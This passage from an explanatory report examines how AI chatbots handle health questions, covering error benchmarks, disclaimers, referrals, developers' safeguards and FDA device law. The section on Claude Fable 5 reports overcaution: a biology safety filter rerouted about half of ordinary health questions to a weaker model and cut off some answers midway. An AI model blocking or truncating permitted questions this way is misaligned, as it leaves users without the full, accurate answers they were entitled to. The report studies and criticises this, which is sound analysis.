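The revised results give the share of cases in which an answer contained at least one potentially severe error. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports the best and worst rates among general-purpose models. According to AMBOSS's announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026), its specialized tool for clinicians had the lowest rate of all.

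| System or plan | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|
| LiSA, AMBOSS's clinical tool | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5, best general-purpose model | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, worst general-purpose model | 24.5% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

In an early version of NOHARM, GPT-5 made 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1, according to PPC Land. Those figures count errors rather than affected cases, and the researchers have since revised the test, so comparing them with GPT-5.5's 8.9% doesn't measure progress.

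The advantage of clinical tools also depends on the test. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two other clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general-purpose models did better on the study's 1,000 test items.

Klaus and MacCarthy apply the 8.9% rate to GPT-5.5's health answers in general, which goes too far. The NOHARM cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a question about a cold carries less risk. But doctors had written the original questions, and the researchers added any missing details. An ordinary user's message may leave out the most important symptom, as the first description of the brain hemorrhage did. The rate for the public could therefore be higher or lower.

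Omissions account for more than 80% of the severe errors. One error of commission involved a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug. Her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. A doctor can recognize Gemini's answer as risky, but would find it much harder to notice that an otherwise sensible plan lacks one essential test.

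The scoring probably overstates the number of omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. These omissions are dangerous only if the reader assumes the answer is complete.

Even so, the finding complicates the complaint about unrequested advice. NOHARM penalizes a model for omitting an important action, even if the doctor's question didn't mention it. A chatbot that answered only the literal question would raise fewer false alarms, but it would probably score worse because it would leave out more of the warnings and tests that patients need.

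### How doctors compare

In April 2026 the NOHARM researchers also tested 101 generalist physicians on the same cases. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The main score combined two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. A doctor who recommends one excellent test and nothing else has high precision but low recall. Both measures give more weight to actions with more serious consequences, so an error that could cause severe harm counts 24 times as much as one that could cause mild harm.

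Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided doctors and the best models working alone. Doctors who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either GPT-5.4's or the doctors' own, so the doctors had also thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed.

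This resembles the second loss in the Oxford experiment, where people saw a relevant suggestion and didn't use it. Here the participants were qualified doctors, so lack of medical training can't be the only reason. Some may have rejected advice deliberately or written shorter plans than they would for a real patient. The scoring may also favor AI, because the researchers used eight language models to generate the original list of possible actions. Actions that models commonly suggest were more likely to be on the list, though physicians then decided whether each was appropriate.

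The doctors' errors were also less often diagnostic, and more often about counseling patients, than the models' errors. The doctors were generalists answering questions that other generalists had referred to specialists, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better than the specialists who would normally answer.

### From a risky answer to an injury

None of these studies counted injuries. The Oxford participants weren't ill, the donated histories don't show what people did after closing the chat, and Wu and colleagues warn that their rates are not the rates of real clinical events. A risky answer causes an injury only if someone acts on it and the action does harm:

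injury rate = share of answers that are risky × share of users who act on them × share of those users who come to harm

If 20% of health conversations contain a risky answer, a third of the users who receive one follow it, and 1% of those who follow it come to harm, then about one health conversation in 1,500 leads to harm. If 10% come to harm, it is one in 150. The 20% figure is close to the rate among the donated conversations, but the other two are assumptions, and the result depends just as much on them.

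People in the Oxford experiment did not use at least half of the chatbots' relevant suggestions, so they may ignore some dangerous advice as well. But they had no reason to fear the consequences of a wrong choice. In the Sichuan trial, where patients were actually ill, offering a chatbot changed the drugs and tests they received.

An injury rate would also have to be compared with the rate for whatever people would have done otherwise. In the Oxford experiment, the alternative was usually an internet search, and people who used it were better at naming the condition than those who used a chatbot. Someone far from a clinic may have no reliable alternative, and doing nothing carried the highest risk in NOHARM. Yet Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral also does the most harm where doctors are hard to reach. They propose monitoring chatbots' health advice through donated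 conversations, much as regulators monitor drugs after approval. To detect injuries, such a program would also have to ask donors what they did next and how they fared.

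## What developers changed: warnings, questions and filters

Developers have changed how their chatbots handle health questions without waiting for figures on injuries. They have added warnings to answers, written rules to guide training, made chatbots ask questions before answering, and used filters to stop a model from answering some questions. These safeguards act on different parts of a conversation, so one that corrects misplaced confidence may not prevent a diagnosis the user never asked for.

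### Explicit disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers include a statement that the model is not a doctor. They collected 500 common health questions from internet searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years in the results are the models' release dates.

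A phrase such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" counted as a disclaimer, but a suggestion to see a doctor did not. By this definition, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly reflects its answers about mental health. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers but in only 0.3% of its answers about medication. Excluding mental health, its average was about 13%. Disclaimers did become less common, but most answers about physical illness had none even at the start.

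Disclaimer rates also varied as much between companies as between years. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 the gap had nearly closed. The rate was 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and zero for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

The researchers also tested 1,500 medical images and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, so the average across the four 2025 models should be about 10%.

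### Referrals to a doctor

A model can still advise people to see a doctor after it stops stating that it isn't one. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 real messages from online consultation sites and collected 908 responses (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Each message described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for advice. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 40 of the messages as high urgency, 110 as intermediate and 77 as low, meaning that online advice was enough at first.

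GPT-4o then rated each response on a five-step scale: no warning, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or worsen, plain advice to see a doctor, and urgent advice to see one. About 97% of the responses recommended a medical professional in some form, and all four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent messages.

This is consistent with the near disappearance of disclaimers. The scale records only the highest step a response reaches, so "I'm not a doctor, but you should make an appointment" counts only as a referral. Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no explicit disclaimers in the first, and 89% of its responses in the second contained a plain or urgent referral.

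| Model | Plain or urgent referral | Urgent referrals | Urgent referrals for low-urgency messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 51 | 2 |

Referrals matched urgency less closely than the overall trend suggests. GPT-4o gave only 21 urgent referrals for messages above low urgency, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients got something weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals when only 40 messages were highly urgent, so at least 47 of its referrals overstated the urgency. The other counts in the paper imply that GPT-4o, Claude and Grok each referred about two thirds or more of the low-urgency patients to a doctor without conditions. These figures depend on urgency ratings by two people, one of them not a physician, and on GPT-4o's grading, which agreed only moderately well with doctors'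 grading.

### Whether warnings help

The argument for disclaimers is that readers can't tell from a fluent answer whether anyone qualified has checked it. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They found that models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, and they worry that readers will overestimate these models most. Reis and colleagues consider a disclaimer or a referral the minimum standard, and cite an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

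In some research, disclaimers alone had little effect on what people thought or did. One reason may be repetition. If a chatbot tells nearly everyone to see a doctor, the recommendation doesn't help a user decide whether their symptom matters. Someone who follows it for a mild rash takes up an appointment, and someone who has learned to ignore it may also ignore it when they have chest pain.

Disclaimers can also take the place of useful advice. OpenAI classes two such replies as violations in its *Model Spec* (2025), the written rules for how its models should behave. In one, the chatbot tells a suicidal user, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one," and gives a hotline number. In the other, a user asks about buying a stock, and the chatbot explains that it isn't a licensed adviser but offers nothing to help the user think about the decision.

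Disclaimers are a poor remedy for unrequested diagnoses and confident errors. A chatbot that says "I'm not a doctor, but you seem depressed" has still given a diagnosis the user didn't request. The disclaimer also doesn't help the user tell right claims from wrong ones, because it applies equally to both. A conditional referral, such as "see a doctor if the fever lasts beyond three days", is more informative because it gives the user something to check.

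### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

Written rules can change what a chatbot claims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 instructs models to give users information on medical, legal and financial matters "without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give. That December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the document (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

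In OpenAI's medical example, a user gets dizzy on standing up, can't see, and asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) violates the rule. The approved reply explains that such dizziness typically results from orthostatic hypotension and lists dehydration, certain drugs, and heart or nerve conditions as common causes. It also suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor.

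Both replies name the same condition, but the approved one makes a claim about people in general and leaves room for other causes, which corrects an overly firm diagnosis. This user had asked what was wrong with them. The rule is less clear when a user asks about something else. A chatbot could volunteer information about depression to someone who wanted help with an email and still not make a definitive claim.

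The example also helps explain why disclaimers could nearly disappear while referrals remained common. Under the rule, a model should say that it isn't a professional "and/or" recommend qualified help. The approved reply only recommends help, so Sharma and colleagues would have counted it as having no disclaimer.

The *Model Spec* has a separate rule that models should avoid providing diagnoses in conversations about mental health. Yet OpenAI also wants models to volunteer concern in some cases. In one example, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for flights to Iceland to "connect the final dots". The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision and suggests talking to a professional or a loved one, without naming mania or giving any flights. Anthropic's prompts for Claude's Fable models similarly ban naming a psychological condition the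 user hasn't mentioned.

Anthropic has published less about how Claude should answer questions on physical illness. When it introduced Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behavior it wants from the model, Anthropic said it might give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a warning to users that Claude can make mistakes and should not replace qualified medical advice. The article also quotes Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Adams as saying that people should "absolutely still check the information" when every detail matters.

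Rules about how customers may use a chatbot are easily confused with rules about how the model answers. OpenAI's usage policies, updated on 29 October 2025, prohibit customers from using its tools for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's alert. Rumors spread that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical questions. OpenAI denied this, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, and its head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said ChatGPT could still help people understand complex medical topics.

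Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models by comparing their answers with their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on the rule about regulated advice, which covers medicine. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but this gap between rules and behavior is a reason to test models as well as read their rules.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

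OpenAI wrote its own test for this purpose, HealthBench, which it released in 2025. It consists of realistic health conversations, each with a list of criteria that physicians wrote for the next reply. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something the reply should do, and negative points if it describes something harmful or unhelpful. A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is:

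score = points earned / highest possible positive points

The criteria cover context and uncertainty as well as facts, so a reply can lose points for failing to ask an important question or for sounding too sure. Suppose physicians wrote these five criteria for the dizziness question:

| Hypothetical criterion | Points | "You have orthostatic hypotension" | OpenAI's approved reply | Approved reply plus a question |
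|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a drop in blood pressure | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mentions other possible causes | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about medication or fainting | +6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Presents one diagnosis as certain | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 22 | | −1 (−5%) | 16 (73%) | 22 (100%) |

This kind of test can penalize overconfidence without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. It is less reliable at catching unrequested claims, because physicians have to anticipate them when writing the criteria. If the approved reply added that the user also seemed to have an anxiety disorder, it would still score 73% unless a criterion penalized that claim.

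In June 2026 OpenAI reported health test results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which it had released in May to all ChatGPT users, including those who don't pay. On a combination of tests that included HealthBench Professional, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's latest Thinking models, which reason longer before answering. It also did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March.

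OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on every criterion, including accuracy and communication. They also found that it was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for context it needed.

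These are strong results, but OpenAI wrote the test, recruited the physicians and chose the conversations. More than 260 physicians advise the company on what a good answer looks like, and their feedback shapes both the model's behavior and the criteria for judging it. A model can therefore learn this group's preferences without improving as much by other doctors' standards. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model. Writing a single reply to a stranger's message is also an unusual task for doctors, who normally ask several questions and examine the patient.

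OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for possible factual errors in real health conversations. It reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, this could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Because the monitors look for factual errors, they wouldn't flag a correct diagnosis that nobody requested. GPT-5.5 led general-purpose models on NOHARM, which is more independent evidence because OpenAI didn't design that test.

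### Asking before answering

In the Oxford experiment, participants' first messages often left out a symptom needed to identify the condition. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which Google researchers tested whether a chatbot could obtain such details by asking. The studies involved 163 Americans with their own health questions.

Early interviews with small groups showed that people accept a chatbot's questions but can easily overlook them. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer. In the second, the chatbot put questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

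The researchers therefore moved the questions into the main conversation and put the best answer so far in a separate column. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing details and compared it with the ordinary model. Each of the 130 participants used both, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Trained to ask | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
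| First replies with no question | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average conversation length, questions about symptoms | 5.0 turns | 3.3 turns |
| Average conversation length, other questions | 3.4 turns | 4.4 turns |

In a direct comparison, participants found the trained version more helpful, better tailored to them and better at understanding their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, or on which chatbot they would choose next time. The last result is a little disappointing, since we might expect people to want to reuse a chatbot they find more helpful.

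The study measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right. Only the trained version had the two-column design, so the study also can't separate the effect of that design from the effect of the questions. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which just instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse, so models probably need training to do it well. Even so, nine in ten of the ordinary model's first replies contained no questions, which could plausibly explain the premature answers seen in other tests.

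Questions help reduce confident errors because they give the chatbot more evidence before it answers. They only partly address unrequested diagnoses. If a tired user wants help with an email, asking how long they have slept badly is gentler than telling them they are depressed, but it still turns the conversation to their health.

### The system in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's trial of AMIE, an experimental system designed to question patients more thoroughly, with people who had real medical appointments. AMIE runs on a general Gemini model with no additional medical training. It keeps a working list of possible diagnoses and the facts that would distinguish them, and uses these to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes what the patient has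 written and asks for corrections.

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. The analysis covers the 98 who attended the visit. All had a single main complaint, and clinic staff had determined that none needed emergency care. The researchers excluded mental health complaints and patients known to be pregnant.

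A physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was in danger or severely distressed, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but that result is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%.

The supervisors stepped in with comments three times. They clarified one patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency, clarified when a patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. None of these met the criteria for a stop, but the first two concerned information that a person at home would need.

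Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors reviewed the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis:

| Where AMIE had placed the final diagnosis | Patients |
|---|---|
| First on its list | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 (about 75%) |
| Among the first seven | 88 of 98 (90%) |

Tentative wording suits such a system because AMIE would have been wrong 44% of the time if it had told each patient that they had the first condition on its list. Instead, it presented several possibilities to discuss with a doctor, with a clear disclaimer. But most conditions on a long list are wrong, so a patient may worry about six illnesses they don't have.

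The standard for accuracy also wasn't fully independent of AMIE. The doctors received its conversation and list before the visit, although in 16 of 60 survey responses they reported not having had a chance to read them. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis came from a doctor's judgement, without a test to confirm it. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases. Its list may have influenced some doctors, or the illnesses may have been easier to recognize.

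Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinic doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only the text chat to work from, while the doctors could examine patients and read what AMIE had written.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether patients got better care, or even a better diagnosis, than they would have without AMIE. It does show that a chatbot can take a medical history from screened patients while a physician watches. Ordinary chatbot users have no physician watching, and no clinic staff have first ruled out an emergency for them.

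### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

A filter acts before or during an answer and can keep the main model from replying. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request for signs of dangerous work in areas such as biology. If a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers were meant to keep people from using Fable 5 to build biological weapons, not to improve medical advice.

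Many health questions triggered Claude Fable 5's safety filter. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches. The system sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 and cut off another 21 answers partway through, so Fable 5 fully answered only 236.

| Type of question | Sent to the weaker model |
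|---|---|
| **By subject** | |
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mental health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| **By what the user wanted to know** | |
| Outlook or severity | 101 of 160 (63%) |
| What a condition is | 137 of 276 (50%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 1 of 55 (2%) |

The system rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but let Fable 5 answer "Does a lump mean cancer?" It also treated a question about whether low blood pressure causes blue lips differently from one about high blood pressure. Disease names seem to have mattered more than the risk of the answer, but the researchers can't confirm this because they didn't test rewordings of the same question.

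The filter intercepted half of the requests for general information and almost none of those for a diagnosis or treatment, which is nearly the opposite of what preventing diagnostic claims requires. It was meant to target weapons, so it didn't fail at its intended purpose, but the result shows that a filter for one danger offers little protection against another.

The 48.6% is not a refusal rate, since Opus 4.8 may have answered most of those questions well. Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record how it responded. Anthropic had estimated that the filters would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all uses, including programming. The interrupted answers are a clearer problem, because a reader may get the reassuring half of an explanation without the warning that was meant to follow.

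The measurement also covers only four days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic and refining the filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

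The August update reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company expected large improvements for questions about symptoms and lab results. If the same reduction applied to the 500 questions, their rerouting rate would drop from 48.6% to about 7%. But the 85% figure covers all biology requests, so the change for health questions could be larger or smaller.

When the filter switches a conversation to a less capable model, a notice appears and a label shows which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation stays with that model unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, memory and connected data, so a linked health record could trigger the filter even if the user typed nothing medical.

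### Matching the safeguard to the complaint

Suppose a user asks which antacids are safe with ibuprofen, and the chatbot says they have an ulcer. A disclaimer would leave this claim in place. Fable 5's filter would at most pass the question to another model, which could make the same claim. OpenAI's rule against definitive advice would soften the claim to something like "stomach pain with ibuprofen can be a sign of an ulcer". That answer is less confident, but it still raises a subject the user didn't ask about.

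Mentioning an ulcer may be right in this case, because ibuprofen can cause ulcers. The most useful reply would answer the question about antacids and then ask whether the user has had stomach pain or black stools. So asking questions comes closest to dealing with both complaints, provided the chatbot asks only when something in the message suggests a reason to. Google's studies didn't test that condition, because their participants all had a health question.

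Only a rule about what a chatbot may volunteer addresses unrequested claims directly. Anthropic has such a rule for psychological conditions in its Fable models, but an equally strict ban for physical illness would also block warnings like the one that led Natallia Tarrien, who had pre-eclampsia, to go to hospital. A better rule would require a specific reason in what the user wrote before the chatbot raised a health concern, and would favor advice about what to do over naming a disease. Developers could test the rule with HealthBench's method by adding conversations about emails, recipes and travel in which most replies should contain no medical remarks.

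## When the law treats a chatbot as a medical device or a doctor

Developers wrote these safeguards and can change them at any time. Which binding rules apply depends on how the law classifies a chatbot. The maker of a medical device may have to satisfy a regulator before selling it, and anyone who practices medicine needs a license. A chatbot that counts as neither a device nor a doctor is mainly subject to consumer protection law and lawsuits.

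### How US law defines a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the statute, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The same program could therefore be a device if one company sells it for diagnosis, but not if another sells it for a use the statute doesn't cover.

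A product's intended use depends on more than its label. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines it by the maker's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from advertising and other statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

Even software with a health purpose may fall outside the definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software function, two of which matter for chatbots.

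One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk products that mention disease, such as an app that promotes exercise because it may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the statute does not exclude this second group.

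"Low risk" has a narrow meaning here. A product doesn't qualify if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that could injure someone, such as a laser. The FDA acknowledges in one example that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but still considers it low risk because the manufacturer makes no claims about disease. This approach works well for a step counter, but a chatbot's main danger is wrong information.

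The other exclusion is for software that supports clinicians. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
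4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so they don't rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition no matter how good its advice is. The FDA says software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

But the FDA doesn't regulate everything that meets the definition of a medical device. Its older policy on medical apps lists functions it doesn't intend to regulate, including programs that turn a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions and advise users when to see a doctor. A symptom checker can therefore be a medical device in law even if the FDA has never reviewed it.

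### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA issued new versions of its guidance on both exclusions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

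The most notable change for clinicians' software concerns the third condition, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. In 2022 the FDA took the view that software giving a single specific answer, instead of a list of options, did not qualify for the exclusion. It still holds that view but no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may offer a doctor a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and the doctor reviews it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January.

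The wellness guidance changed more for consumers. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness-band maker, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The agency argued that such estimates are inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The new guidance includes an example of a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure and still counts as a wellness product, provided the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims.

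The FDA also lets a wellness product tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful when a reading is outside the usual range, but the notice may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. Anthropic's prompts for its Fable models set a similar limit for mental health.

Neither document explains how the rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Gonzalez and Newberger note that neither specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the reissued guidance for clinicians' software does list "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe. For software that advises patients, the FDA refers readers to its existing policies and promises to add examples as those products evolve. The agency doesn't say what happens when a general-purpose product gives a patient a diagnosis and its maker says it was never meant to.

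### Three outputs under the test

| Chatbot output | Wellness policy | Exclusion for clinicians' software | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stomach acid often causes burning after meals" | Not needed | Not needed | Not a device function |
| "Your resting heart rate has risen this year" | Available if the purpose is fitness | Unavailable | Outside device review if kept to wellness |
| "You're showing signs of depression", in reply to a request for help with an email | Unavailable | Unavailable | Device function if the maker intends it |

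General information about a disease is the easiest case. A medical textbook isn't a device, and the FDA's policy on medical apps treats electronic reference works the same way. This holds even if the information is badly wrong, because the definition of a device depends on purpose, not accuracy.

The wearable reading is harder to classify. When ChatGPT advised the columnist Geoffrey Fowler to talk to his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate, it stayed close to what the wellness guidance allows. The F for heart health is more doubtful, because a failing grade suggests that something is medically wrong, and Fowler took it to his doctor. Still, the grade names no disease, and the guidance allows references to good cardiovascular health. The exclusion for clinicians' software wouldn't apply even if a doctor had asked for the grade, because its first condition rules out patterns, and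 the FDA treats repeated sensor readings as a pattern.

The unrequested diagnosis qualifies for neither exclusion, because it names a disease and addresses a patient. Whether it makes the chatbot a device therefore depends entirely on intended use, not on whether the user wanted the diagnosis. If anything, a diagnosis that appears in a reply about an email is harder to regulate than a requested one, because the maker can plausibly say that nobody intended it.

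### Whether "not intended for diagnosis" should settle the matter

OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A good argument for accepting such a statement is that makers can't control how people use general tools. A kitchen scale doesn't become a medical device when someone with diabetes weighs their food on it. If users' habits decided the question, search engines could be medical devices too. Similarly, under the regulation on intended use, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its authorized device for an unapproved purpose doesn't by itself prove that the maker intended that use.

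But a chatbot differs from a kitchen scale because its maker trains it to produce the answers. A disclaimer can fairly hold people responsible for putting a general tool to medical use, since they have gone beyond its stated purpose. When a chatbot gives a diagnosis the user didn't request, the user has not put it to medical use.

OpenAI's conduct also gives some evidence of a medical purpose. It invites users to connect their medical records, promotes a story in which ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and has published ratings that put its model's health answers above physicians'. None of this proves that OpenAI intends ChatGPT to diagnose, since records also help people prepare for appointments. But the regulation allows the FDA to consider this kind of evidence, so the disclaimer should count as evidence but not settle the matter.

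When a product has several functions, the FDA already assesses the device functions without treating the whole product as a device. For ChatGPT, this could mean reviewing the feature that interprets medical records but not the one that writes emails. That division would be sensible for requested diagnoses but would do little about unrequested ones, because they can appear in functions the FDA doesn't review.

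### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA had already asked outside experts about generative AI in mental health devices at a meeting on 6 November 2025. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that panel members seemed shocked by the agency's questions and were at times lost for words.

On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the agency's proposal for judging risk on two scales. The first measures whether the software gives information without directing the user, directs an action, or acts autonomously. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. An explanation of heartburn would score low on both. Telling someone with chest pain to stay at home directs an action and could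 be fatal.

The paper also suggests evaluating generative AI somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, with examinations (benchmark tests), supervised practice and periodic checks. The FDA is considering further evidence from real patients' messages, actors playing patients or prospective studies. The Oxford experiment strongly supports including people, because the models did much better alone than with users. The disputed triage test shows that a model's score can also depend on whether it must choose a lettered answer.

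The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes no policy changes and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's work. The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Yet the FDA lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of these products, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes.

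In September the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. It described commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview. That matches current practice, but the law would allow the FDA to act against a chatbot whose maker intended it to diagnose.

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as one the agency planned to develop. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later, so formal rules for generative AI could also take years.

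### AB 489 and other state laws

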